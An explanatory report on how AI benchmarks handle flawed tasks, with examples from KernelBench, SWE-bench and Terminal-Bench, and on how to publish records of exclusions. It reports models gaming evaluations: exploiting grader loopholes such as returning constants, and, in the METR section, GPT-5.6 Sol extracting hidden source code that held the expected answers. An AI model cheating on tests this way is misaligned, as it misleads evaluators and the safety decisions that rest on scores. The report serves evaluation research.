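When researchers disagree about which tasks to drop, the best response is to recompute the results under several defensible rules. For KernelBench, these could be the full set, the set without provably constant tasks, the set without tasks that fail the output rules, and the set that also leaves out tasks with inefficient baselines. Listing each model's rank under every rule would show changes like DeepSeek-R1's jump on GSM8K. If the models' order is the same under every rule, the disagreement does not affect that comparison.

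For pass rates, a team can check every exclusion rule at once. Suppose model A leads model B by g tasks on the full set, and that among the disputed tasks, A alone passed a of them and B alone passed b. Depending on which disputed tasks the team removes, A's lead can range from g − a to g + b tasks. If g exceeds a, no choice of exclusions can reverse the order. In the example with 20 broken tasks, g is 0 and both a and b are 6, so the ranking depends entirely on which tasks are removed.

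On Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 43.72% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42.70%, a gap of about 7 tasks out of 730. In its reviews, OpenAI judged at least 200 of the benchmark's tasks broken. If Sonnet 4.5 passed eight or more of those that Sonnet 4 failed, excluding just those tasks would put Sonnet 4 ahead.

Chance could also explain so small a gap. Scale AI calculates a separate margin of error for each score, which comes to about 3.6 points for both models. Treating the scores as independent would give the difference a margin of about 5.1 points. But both models attempted the same tasks, so a paired comparison is more precise. It uses only the tasks that exactly one model passed. If there are d of these in a suite of N tasks and the models are close, the 95% margin for the difference is approximately

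1.96 × √d / N

If the two models disagreed on 61 tasks, with Sonnet 4.5 winning 34 and Sonnet 4 winning 27, the difference would be 1.0 point with a margin of error of 2.1 points. That seven-task lead would clearly favor Sonnet 4.5 only if the models disagreed on about ten tasks in total. The margin covers chance variation in the tasks and results but not uncertainty about the exclusion rule, so researchers should recalculate it for each filtered set.

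For speedups, the equivalent is to divide one model's running time by the other's on each shared task, take the logarithm of each ratio, and calculate the mean and its margin of error. If the mean over 100 tasks is 0.10 and the standard deviation is 0.8, one model is about 11% faster on average, but the 95% interval runs from 6% slower to 29% faster.

Comparing speed only on tasks that both models solved keeps the baselines from affecting the result, but the excluded tasks still depend on which models are compared. At level 1, Zhang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 solved 75 tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 83, so both solved between 58 and 75 of the same tasks. This shared set leaves out every task that either model failed, and adding a weaker model would shrink it further. The speed comparison should therefore include each model's pass rate on the whole suite.

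## Choosing whether to remove, repair or keep a task

Researchers who agree that a task is flawed can still disagree about whether to remove, repair or keep it. The best choice depends on what they want to use the score to claim, and the groups that worked on KernelBench and SWE-bench had different aims.

### Four policies

| Group | Benchmark | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| METR | KernelBench | remove most flawed tasks, modify some |
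| Scaling Intelligence Lab | KernelBench | repair flawed tasks, replace only those that nobody can repair |
| Lange and colleagues | KernelBench, levels 1 and 2 | remove any task that fails one of five tests |
| OpenAI | SWE-bench Verified and Pro | stop reporting or recommending the whole benchmark |

METR spent only about four engineer-weeks measuring how well models speed up GPU code, and filtering out flawed tasks suited the limited time. METR modified a task when a small change was enough, for example by varying the weights so that a program could not store the answers.

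Scaling Intelligence Lab maintains a benchmark that teams at Meta, Nvidia and other companies use, so any task it deletes disappears for all of them. It replaced only tasks that were "fundamentally unfixable". It kept odd-looking operations that occur in real use or expose a difficult edge case.

Lange and colleagues wanted to know how much of their own system's speedup came from loopholes. A strict filter makes remaining loopholes less likely, but it also removes some fair tests. They were also building a new set of tasks, which gave them less reason to repair the old ones.

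OpenAI, which uses benchmark scores in safety decisions, concluded in 2026 that neither version of SWE-bench was reliable enough to recommend.

### How KernelBench v0.1 repaired its tasks

Many of Scaling Intelligence Lab's repairs changed only the size of a task's inputs. The lab shrank some inputs and enlarged others so that every task in levels 1 and 2 would run in 1 to 15 milliseconds.

Other repairs changed the calculation. In level 1, the lab corrected tasks that multiplied their inputs by a number that pushed the outputs close to zero. It also replaced two tasks, one that multiplied many numbers together and one that computed a loss from the angle between vectors.

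In level 2, the lab reordered operations that cancelled each other. Some tasks enlarged an image and then shrank it, and others applied softmax after an average had left only one value. Reordering doesn't always repair a task. Swapping the softmax and the average, for example, still gives a constant, because the softmax outputs always have the same average. Averaging over positions instead of channels leaves one value per channel, so the softmax output can vary.

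The level 3 repairs were to recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step. Like METR, the lab rewrote the networks to take their internal state as an input, so the grader can give the same state to the reference program and the model's program. The new versions also return the state as an output.

Repairing one fault can make another worse. For example, a task's inputs might be enlarged so that a loss function runs long enough to time. If the loss is an average, making the input 100 times larger makes the result vary only a tenth as much, so the task may become easier to pass by returning a constant. This is a good reason to repeat every check after a repair, including those the original task passed.

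### What each choice costs

*Benchmarks as Software* describes filtering as trading coverage for precision, and Lange and colleagues' filter shows how large the loss of coverage can be. In level 1, it drops softmax, four normalization tasks and four loss functions. In level 2, it keeps only 31 of the 100 fusion tasks, which reduces their share of the suite from half to 28%, so the average mostly reflects single operations. Averaging each level separately would correct this imbalance but would not restore coverage of the dropped tasks.

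Removal can also change rankings. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) reviews BenchMarker, a tool that looks for flaws in multiple-choice questions. Removing questions with writing errors changed the models' ranking more than removing questions at random did. As the review points out, the remaining questions may differ in content and difficulty, so the new ranking is not necessarily more accurate.

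The main drawback of repairing a task is that it creates a new one, and old scores may not apply to it. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* explains that a team can regrade old responses if it corrects only the answer key or the grader. If the team changes the models' input, it has to run the models on the task again.

After loosening an unfair SWE-bench test, evaluators can rerun it on saved patches. If they instead add a missing requirement to the prompt, they have to run every model again. Enlarging a KernelBench input also requires new model runs, because models write their programs for the input sizes they are given.

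Repairs can also introduce flaws. In one BenchMarker experiment, three language models rewrote questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. The share of questions with at least two detected flaws fell from 97% to 64–68%, but BenchMarker detected new flaws in 56–68% of the rewritten questions. These figures are rough because the tool makes mistakes, but they are high enough that automatic repairs need review before they are accepted.

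A repair must also address the part of the task that failed. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) examines a benchmark in which agents try to trigger known software bugs. If a task describes one bug but the patched software fixes another, stricter grading cannot help. Switching to a later version of the software may introduce unrelated changes. The paper recommends testing a repaired task with inputs that should pass and inputs that should fail, and rebuilding or removing the task if the target bug is still uncertain.

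Keeping a flawed task takes no work at first and keeps new scores comparable with old ones, but it leaves the error in the scores. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and the graders for 20 of them reject every answer. A model that solves 50% of the sound tasks scores 40%, and a successor that solves 90% of them scores 72%. No model can score above 80%, so later models can gain at most 8 more points and progress seems to stop. When the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, OpenAI could not tell from the scores whether the models or the tasks were responsible.

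### Retiring a whole benchmark

OpenAI said it stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified because of training leakage and tests that reject correct solutions. Leakage is the stronger argument for retirement, because engineers can repair a test but cannot remove a solution from models that have already learned it. OpenAI urged other developers to stop reporting the benchmark too, and recommended SWE-bench Pro until better benchmarks were available.

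Less than six months later, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation. It advised developers to examine Pro results carefully but did not ask them to stop reporting the scores. It explained that the tasks come from issues and code changes that people wrote for each other, often after long discussions, so the description and the tests may not match. It called for new benchmarks written by experienced developers specifically to test models.

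This argument supports replacing a benchmark when its source keeps producing the same fault. But repair was possible in this case, since Dan and colleagues released a revised version of Pro. OpenAI's short-lived recommendation also shows that retiring a benchmark is risky, because the replacement may seem sounder only because fewer people have checked it.

*Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) recommends that developers plan for a benchmark's retirement when they create it. It also recommends that outside bodies, such as government AI authorities or industry consortia, help enforce retirements, and that benchmark developers be able to appeal. Outside involvement would be useful because companies such as OpenAI compete on the benchmarks they criticize. Retirement seems justified when leakage is widespread or when too few sound tasks remain to support the claim. If a benchmark has many faults but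 its tasks are still private, repairing it may take less work than starting again.

### Matching the choice to the claim

**Absolute ability.** Claims about what share of some kind of work a model can do need the cleanest suite, because every flawed task can move the score. METR (2026) gives an extreme example when discussing the limits of its time horizon measure. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, with length measured by the time a skilled person would need. METR usually reports the 50% horizon. Measuring a 99% horizon would require far fewer than 1% of tasks to be broken. If 2% were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

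Either removal or repair can support an absolute claim, but after a removal the claim has to be limited to what the remaining tasks test. For example, a KernelBench score that excludes softmax is not evidence about a model's performance on softmax.

Errors that make a benchmark's absolute scores useless can still leave its ranking of models intact. Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* cites an experiment with new test images for ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the order of the models hardly changed. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes a harder test, in which researchers trained the same model designs on a noisy dataset that resembled ImageNet only in size. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

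These results come from image classifiers, and the changes affected all of them in similar ways. But a flawed grader may favor some models' habits over others', as DeepSeek-R1's large rise after the revision of GSM8K suggests. A team that only wants a ranking can therefore keep a flawed task if the flaw affects the compared models about equally, but should remove it otherwise.

Measuring a trend requires using the same tasks and grader over time. In January 2026, METR (2026) removed 15 tasks from its time horizon suite, changed 53 and added 73. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time of horizons fell from 165 days to 131, which raised the implied growth from about 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold a year. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

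METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty, which it attributes to updating the suite without rigid selection criteria. The margins of error for the two growth rates overlap, and METR added more tasks than it removed, so the change does not measure the effect of removing flawed tasks. It does show that anyone who combines old scores from one suite with new scores from another could mistake a change in tasks for a change in progress.

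A team that has every model's result on every task can remove a task from all past scores without new runs, but a repair that changes the prompt requires rerunning old models, and some may be gone. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because others were no longer publicly available.

**Safety threshold.** When a low score is meant to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, a wrongly low score is usually a worse error than a wrongly high one, which leads to unnecessary scrutiny or delay. Koyejo notes that a developer who misreads a benchmark during development mostly wastes its own effort, while the harm from wrongly approving a model usually falls on people outside the company. On a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests, a wrongly high score is usually the worse error, because a high score is reassuring.

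Suppose a model must score below 60% to be considered safe on some dangerous skill. It passes 52 tasks out of 100, and 12 of its failures are on tasks whose graders may reject correct work:

| Treatment of the 12 doubtful failures | Score |
|---|---|
| Keep them as failures | 52% |
| Remove the tasks | 59% |
| Count them as passes | 64% |

Removing the tasks means assuming that the model would do no better on them than on the rest. Only the last row gives an upper limit. A score of 64% means that the test cannot rule out the ability until someone repairs or regrades those 12 tasks. It does not show that the model is dangerous, since the graders may have been right.

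### A procedure in five steps

The evidence for most of these steps is that organizations already use them, which shows that the steps are practical but not that they make scores more accurate.

1. **State the claim and write the exclusion rules before seeing the scores under comparison.** This step rests mainly on reasoning. A team that knows which model each exclusion helps may favor that model without meaning to. METR's experience with loose selection criteria is indirect support. Reviewers who need to read model attempts can use attempts from other models or hide the models' names.

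2. **Apply the rules to passes and failures alike.** The arithmetic of one-sided audits supports this step. If a full review costs too much, the team can review a random sample of both.

3. **Require evidence about the particular task.** A very high speedup or a low pass rate is a reason to look, but the decision needs something more specific, such as a proof that the output is constant or a test that contradicts the prompt. This is documented practice: OpenAI's engineers had to base their labels and severity ratings on concrete evidence.

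4. **Repair the task if the intended skill survives, and then check it again.** Several projects document this practice. *HLE-Verified* (2026) revised 1,143 exam questions under the rule that each must still test what it originally tested, with as few edits as possible. *Embodied-BenchForge* (2026), a system for building benchmarks about physical environments, puts repaired tasks through the same checks as new ones. For *FactoryBench* (2026), a set of questions about industrial machines, independent solvers answered some corrected questions without seeing the stored answers. They reproduced 19 of 20, though most of the eligible questions did not get this check.

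5. **Have someone without a stake in the result decide doubtful cases.** Expert review of such cases is documented, for example in *HLE-Verified*. But those experts worked within the project, so the case for independence is again mainly reasoning. A person who gains nothing from a higher or lower score has less reason to resolve doubts in one direction.

### Three tasks, three outcomes

The diagonal matrix task in KernelBench can be kept as it is when models are ranked by geometric mean speedup on tasks they all solved. The only fault Lange and colleagues found in it is an inefficient baseline, which casts doubt on the size of the speedup but not on whether a model passed. The baseline inflates every model's speedup on the task by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

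To make an absolute claim about GPU programming, the team needs a fairer baseline. It can time the saved programs against a reference that scales the rows, without rerunning the models. It should leave the original PyTorch program in the prompt, because the faster version would reveal the shortcut.

The pylint task in SWE-bench Verified is a candidate for repair. Its hidden tests require a function name that the prompt doesn't mention, which is specific evidence that a correct fix can fail. A repaired version would still test the intended skill, fixing a problem in a real project. Adding the name to the prompt is easier, but all models would need new runs. Rewriting the tests to check only the program's output takes more work but lets the team regrade saved patches.

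If a model has memorized the developer's fix, neither repair makes its pass good evidence of ability, so evaluators should exclude the task when making an absolute claim. When testing against a safety threshold, they should count a failure on the unrepaired task as a possible pass.

Level 2, task 80 in KernelBench is a task to remove now and repair later. It in effect subtracts each row's maximum from itself, so its output is provably always zero. A repaired version could subtract the mean of all the rows' maximums instead. The output would then depend on the input, and the task would still test whether a model can fuse the same operations.

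But this repair changes the correct answer. Programs that actually computed the old function would fail along with those that just returned zeros. It is therefore best to remove the task from comparisons of existing results and put the repaired version in the next release.

### Discarding a result instead of a task

Sometimes a task is sound and only some results are invalid. METR discarded the 17 programs with CUDA streams, as well as a program that was far too fast, probably because it had picked up the reference program's answer from memory. Neither problem was a reason to remove the tasks, because other programs could still solve them and METR could time those programs properly.

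The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), which publishes benchmarks for computer processors, has separate rules for testers' violations and for unfair benchmark suites. If a tester appears to have broken the rules for running a benchmark, SPEC may require a new result or a correction (SPEC, 2020). If a suite is unfair, SPEC may remove or modify programs in it, republish old results under a new metric, or require new tests.

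SPEC used the first kind of remedy against Intel. TechSpot's *Intel appears to have pulled a fast one on benchmark tests* reports that SPEC marked about 2,600 results invalid because Intel's compiler contained an optimization aimed at one program in the suite. ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024) dates the notices to February 2024.

After rejecting an attempt, a team still has to decide how to score it. METR (2026) found that this decision overwhelmed everything else when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The same runs gave three very different time horizons:

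| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. This effectively removed those tasks for one model only, which makes that model's score hard to compare with other models' scores.

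METR normally counts cheating as failure, which is reasonable for a score meant to reflect honest work. But a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly, so 11.3 hours is not an upper limit on its ability. Closing the loophole and rerunning the task would be more informative than any of the three treatments. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust, so it relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that the model would not enable fully automated AI research.

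## Reporting exclusions so that scores stay comparable

Before KernelFoundry, most papers on systems for writing GPU code reported only average speedups, usually over all the KernelBench tasks, so nobody else could remove the flawed tasks from those averages. Wiedemann and colleagues therefore compared KernelFoundry only with three sets of results whose developers had published the programs, and they re-timed two of those sets on their own GPU.

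### How re-timing changed the comparison

One of the re-timed sets came from the AI CUDA Engineer, an earlier project by Sakana AI. Since 53 of its 229 published programs had failed their stricter tests, Wiedemann and colleagues chose 40 tasks on which the project's fastest program passed, 20 each from levels 1 and 2:

| Programs | GPU | Average speedup, level 1 | Average speedup, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
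| AI CUDA Engineer, as published | H100 | 1.42x | 1.59x |
| AI CUDA Engineer, re-timed | A6000 | 1.01x | 1.61x |
| KernelFoundry | A6000 | 1.24x | 2.10x |

At level 1, KernelFoundry looks worse than the AI CUDA Engineer going by the published average, but better when both run on the same GPU. The first two rows cover the same programs, so the drop from 1.42x to 1.01x comes entirely from differences in the GPU and the rest of the test setup.

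Re-timing can also introduce bias. The older programs may have been tuned to the H100, while KernelFoundry tuned its programs to the A6000. In a separate experiment with two Intel GPUs, Wiedemann and colleagues found that on 70% of tasks, the program tuned for a given GPU ran faster on it than the program tuned for the other. The table may therefore make KernelFoundry look better than it is. Running both sets of programs on both the H100 and the A6000 would measure this effect.

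This comparison includes only tasks for which the AI CUDA Engineer produced correct programs, so 100% of its programs are correct. Wiedemann and colleagues state this rule, so readers know not to treat the 100% as a measure of reliability.

Results for each task also help readers catch mistakes. The paper's summary table lists 40% of the re-timed level 1 programs as faster than the baseline and 50% as more than twice as fast, which is impossible. Readers can look for the correct figure in the per-task results in the paper's appendix.

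### What an exclusion record should contain

An exclusion record is a short account, published with the scores, that lets another team rebuild the filtered set and recalculate the results. The table below lists what it should contain, and the last column gives the entries for Zhang and colleagues' KernelBench-Verified, which excludes three tasks whose correct output is always zero. Those entries come from the paper's introduction, methods and main results, where most readers would look.

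| Item | What to publish | KernelBench-Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version | release number and a way to identify each task's exact files | "complete KernelBench suite" of 250 tasks; **version not stated** |
| Tasks removed | full identifiers | level 2, tasks 23, 80 and 83 |
| Rule and evidence | the test applied and the result for each task | output is constant on all four versions of the inputs, and provably zero |
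| Who decided, and when | names or roles, and whether they had seen the scores | **not stated**; models ran in May 2026 and the paper is dated July 21, 2026 |
| Changes to the grader | new tests, tolerances and skipped checks | four input versions, tolerance of 0.001, two input versions skipped |
| Changes to the baseline | settings, hardware and software | TF32 turned on, H200 GPUs |
| Scores | full set and filtered set | GPT-5.5 scores 0.88x on the filtered set; **full set not stated** |
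| Results per task | passes, running times and, where possible, the programs | **main tables give only averages**; the paper links to a leaderboard and code |

This record lets anyone remove the same three tasks, but some of the gaps matter. The version is important because Scaling Intelligence Lab changed the inputs of many tasks for v0.1 while keeping the task numbers. Task numbers can also be ambiguous within one version. Zhang and colleagues report skipping one input version each for "Problem 90" and "Problem 98", but levels 1 and 2 both have tasks with those numbers.

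The date of the decision would show whether the team chose the rule before it saw which models benefited. GPT-5.5 had found the shortcut in all three excluded tasks. The date matters little here, because anyone can check the algebra. It would matter more for a rule that depends on a judgment, such as whether a baseline is inefficient.

The missing full-set score can be estimated. GPT-5.5 solved 243 of the 247 remaining tasks, with a geometric mean speedup of 0.88x. Its speedups on the three excluded tasks were 71x, 34x and 235x. Adding them gives

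(0.88²⁴³ × 71 × 34 × 235)^(1/246) ≈ 0.93

The same calculation raises its level 2 score from 0.85x to 0.98x. These are probably upper limits, because the three speedups may have been measured against the slower baseline without TF32. Even so, three tasks could change the level 2 result from clearly slower than PyTorch to almost as fast.

The paper also uses two denominators. Its leaderboard covers 247 tasks, but it reports that the new baseline mainly affected 21.2% of tasks and the stricter tests 11.6%. Those percentages correspond to 53 and 29 tasks out of 250, a total that includes the three excluded tasks. Giving the number of tasks beside each percentage would prevent confusion.

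For a speed benchmark, the per-task results should include the running times of the baseline and the model's program as well as the speedup. Another team can then substitute a better baseline, as Zhang and colleagues did, without running the models again. If the team also has the programs, it can apply stricter tests.

### Identifying the exact version

Readers often cannot tell from a benchmark's name alone which test a model took. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, describe two reports that gave SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart for nominally the same model. They spent an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code and still could not decide which score to cite. The scores came from different scaffolds, and the version label on the official one had since moved.

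Moghadasi and Ghaderi rated 12 benchmark papers from 0 to 1 on how much they disclose about their evaluations. Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, while four on older benchmarks, such as MMLU and GSM8K, averaged 0.66. One person did all the rating in a single pass, so the exact figures are uncertain.

One recurring fault was "silent subsetting", in which a team runs only part of a benchmark without saying so, usually to save money. A smaller set is fine if the team reports it, as Epoch AI does for SWE-bench Verified.

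A version label is reliable only if it always refers to the same files. A label such as "latest" can refer to different files next month. A hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, is safer because it changes whenever the contents do. None of the eight agent papers identified its software environment by a hash.

Each release of *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a computer-use benchmark, has a list of task hashes and fixed labels for the task data, websites, code and operating system images. The developers correct mistakes in a new release and leave the old one unchanged. They advise comparing results only within one release.

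*The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) describes a similar policy for KNOWS, a web research benchmark. Its developers log every change to a task or grader as a new version and archive the earlier ones, so that people can still interpret and reproduce old results.

A task can change even when its archived files do not, so the record should also include the date of each run. *Benchmarks as Software* found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Twelve of these had broken since release because of outside changes, for example to software packages or websites. A score from the week of release and one from six months later may therefore come from different tests, even if both are labelled 2.0.

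### Linking scores across versions

Suppose an old model has a score on version 1 of a benchmark and a new model has a score on version 2. The difference between them mixes progress in the models with changes to the suite. Running the old model on version 2 separates the two:

total difference = (new model on version 2 − old model on version 2) + (old model on version 2 − old model on version 1)

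The first bracket is the difference between the models, and the second is the effect of changing the suite. In this hypothetical example, each version has 100 tasks, and the table gives the number that each model passes:

| Tasks | Old model, version 1 | Old model, version 2 | New model, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 unchanged | 45 | 45 | 49 |
| 15 repaired for version 2 | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| 15 removed after version 1 | 3 | – | – |
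| 15 added in version 2 | – | 8 | 9 |
| Total | 50 | 62 | 68 |

The new model scores only 6 points higher than the old one on the new test. Their published scores of 50% and 68% differ by 18 points, but 12 of those points come from the change of test.

If the old model is no longer available, its saved results on the 70 unchanged tasks still allow a comparison with the new model. The old model passed 45 and the new model passed 49, a difference of 5.7 percentage points. This comparison is less certain because it uses fewer tasks. If the two models had different results on 12 of the 70 tasks, the margin of error would be 9.7 points, too large to say which model is better.

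Terminal-Bench provides a real example of linked versions. The team behind *Benchmarks as Software* ran 19 agents, each a combination of a model and a scaffold, on both version 2.0 and the repaired version 2.1. Individual scores changed by up to 12 points and agents moved by up to three places, although the overall order stayed similar, with a rank correlation of 0.958. The line that best fits the results is

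score on 2.1 = 2.1 + 1.04 × score on 2.0

Such a formula describes the average change well but is unreliable for converting any one agent's old score. It converts a score of 60% on version 2.0 to 64.5% on version 2.1. But Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code scaffold scored more than 7 points higher than the formula predicts, and the two weakest agents scored lower on version 2.1 than on 2.0, although the formula predicts a rise.

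The per-task results help explain the uneven gains. About 63% of the total change in pass rates on the repaired tasks came from five tasks whose old graders had often rejected valid solutions. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so fixing them barely raised the scores of agents that rarely solve hard tasks.

Both runs also need the same scaffold and time limit. At the standard time limit, GPT 5.4 scored about 20 points higher on Terminal-Bench with OpenAI's Codex scaffold than with the Terminus-2 scaffold. Most of that gap disappeared when the limit was 32 times as long. If the suite and the time limit both change between runs, readers can't tell which change raised the score.

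When METR revised its time horizon suite, it found that re-running old models becomes harder as companies withdraw them. Wiedemann and colleagues could not use several of the models behind the systems they compared with KernelFoundry. When a benchmark is revised, it is therefore worth running current models on both versions while those models are still available. Teams should also save every model's answers so they can regrade them later.

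Without a re-run or a set of shared tasks, the honest option is to report the two scores separately. On a chart, this means starting a new line at the version change instead of joining the points.

### What existing guidance covers

Existing guidance includes most parts of an exclusion record, but they are spread across several proposals. Zhu and colleagues' Agentic Benchmark Checklist has 13 items on reporting. Under these items, developers should, among other things, describe how they found and corrected flaws, estimate the effect of the flaws that remain, and explain how to interpret scores despite them. The checklist has no item specifically for listing removed tasks or for reporting scores with and without them.

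Few benchmarks meet the criteria that would help most here. By a count of the paper's assessments, only MLE-bench and Cybench received credit for explaining how to interpret flawed results, both because the assessors found no significant flaws to explain. The other eight benchmarks offered no such guidance.

Some of the ratings are questionable. SWE-bench Verified received no credit for describing how its developers found and corrected flaws, although OpenAI had published an account of its 2024 review. The assessors may have relied on the paper about the original SWE-bench.

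Zhu and colleagues also show how to adjust a score when a sample of tasks reveals wrong answer keys. If a share e of the keys is wrong and a model's measured pass rate is p, they estimate its true pass rate as

e + (1 − 2e) × p

In their example, which uses the database benchmark BIRD, e is 11.65%, so a measured score of 60% would become 57.7%. The formula reverses the verdict on every task with a wrong key, so it counts each failure there as a success. But a model can disagree with a wrong key and still be wrong. If all the failures on those tasks were real, the true score would be 53%. A list of the affected tasks would let the team regrade them instead of relying on this assumption.

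BetterBench, a 2024 framework, rates the design and documentation of benchmarks. Moghadasi and Ghaderi distinguish it from their own scheme, which checks whether a reader can work out what a team ran. The details it covers include the benchmark version, grader version, number of tasks, scaffold and model settings.

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) comes closest to proposing an exclusion record by calling for "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The audit trail would record how reviewers checked the benchmark, what they removed, what hidden requirements the tests contain and what the developers did about leakage. Ganhotra also proposes that leaderboards show a second score for any part of a benchmark that is cleaner than the rest.

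A second score on only the cleaner tasks can still mislead if the audit that identified them was one-sided, so the audit trail should also record how reviewers chose which tasks to check.

Ganhotra criticizes OpenAI for publishing its conclusions about SWE-bench Pro but not its labels for individual tasks. This is a serious omission, because nobody else can exclude the tasks that OpenAI judged broken and recalculate a model's score. Such labels can also be useful in other research, as when Aggarwal and Hu used OpenAI's 2024 ratings of SWE-bench tasks to test AI auditors.

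*Deprecating Benchmarks* recommends publishing a report when developers retire all or part of a benchmark. The report should cover which parts remain valid, who made the decision and how to interpret past results. *Benchmarks as Software* recommends numbered releases, a hash for each task and a public list of changes.

| Guidance | Benchmark version | Removed tasks | Who decided | Old and new scores |
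|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | – | how developers corrected flaws | – | estimated effect of flaws |
| Moghadasi and Ghaderi | yes, including the grader | number of tasks used | – | – |
| Ganhotra | – | yes | how reviewers worked | score on the cleaner part |
| *Deprecating Benchmarks* | updated version, if any | yes | yes | how to interpret past results |
| *Benchmarks as Software* | yes, with task hashes | public list of changes | – | ran 19 agents on both versions |

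Better records would also help regulators. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission reviewed about 110 publications. Their review, which is research rather than official guidance, notes that the EU AI Act gives benchmarks a role in assessing high-risk systems and classifying general-purpose models, but that it is often hard to trace how, when and by whom a benchmark's data was made. An exclusion record would show how, when and by whom the benchmark was later changed.

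### Whether openness speeds training leakage

The main objection to publishing all this is that future models may learn from it. Developers train models on text from the web, and OpenAI found that leading models had memorized parts of SWE-bench Verified. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study of two older coding benchmarks in which models did better on the problems that most resembled their training data than on those that resembled it least. The gaps ranged from 32% to 62.5%. Leakage of benchmark problems into the training data would explain these gaps, although common kinds of problem may also be easier.

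Some parts of the record are much riskier to publish than others. For a benchmark that is already public, the version, the scores and the identifiers of removed tasks reveal almost nothing. A table of passes and failures shows which tasks are hard but not how to solve them.

Explaining faults is riskier. Stating that the pylint task's hidden tests require a function named get_annotation shows a future model how to pass them. This is harmless if the task is permanently removed, but not if it stays or returns with the same tests.

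Publishing models' programs is even riskier, because they are worked answers to tasks still in use. Yet Wiedemann and colleagues needed those programs to make a fair comparison. One compromise is to publish running times and passes immediately, share the programs with other researchers on request, and release them publicly when the benchmark version is retired.

Another remedy is to keep some tasks private. UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1*, the online version of the checklist, recommends measures against leakage, such as a private test set. Of the benchmarks Zhu and colleagues assessed, only SWE-Lancer and BIRD received credit for having one.

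But private tasks can be flawed too, and outsiders cannot find the flaws. Ganhotra gives the example of Expert-SWE, an internal OpenAI benchmark on which GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 68.5%. OpenAI's announcement did not explain what the benchmark contains or how it was checked. A company can keep its tasks secret and still publish how many it removed, why it removed them, and the scores before and after. An outside evaluator could check the tasks themselves in confidence.

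Developers can also keep adding new tasks, as LiveCodeBench does with programming problems. New tasks are less likely to appear in a model's training data. However, adding tasks does not repair old ones that break, and it keeps changing the suite, so scores from different dates need to be put on a common scale before they can be compared.

There is a strong case for more openness about SWE-bench Pro's public tasks. OpenAI could publish the identifiers of the broken tasks and a general label for each fault, such as "overly strict tests", without revealing the hidden requirements. Anyone with per-task results could then recalculate past scores, and future models would learn very little about how to pass the tasks.
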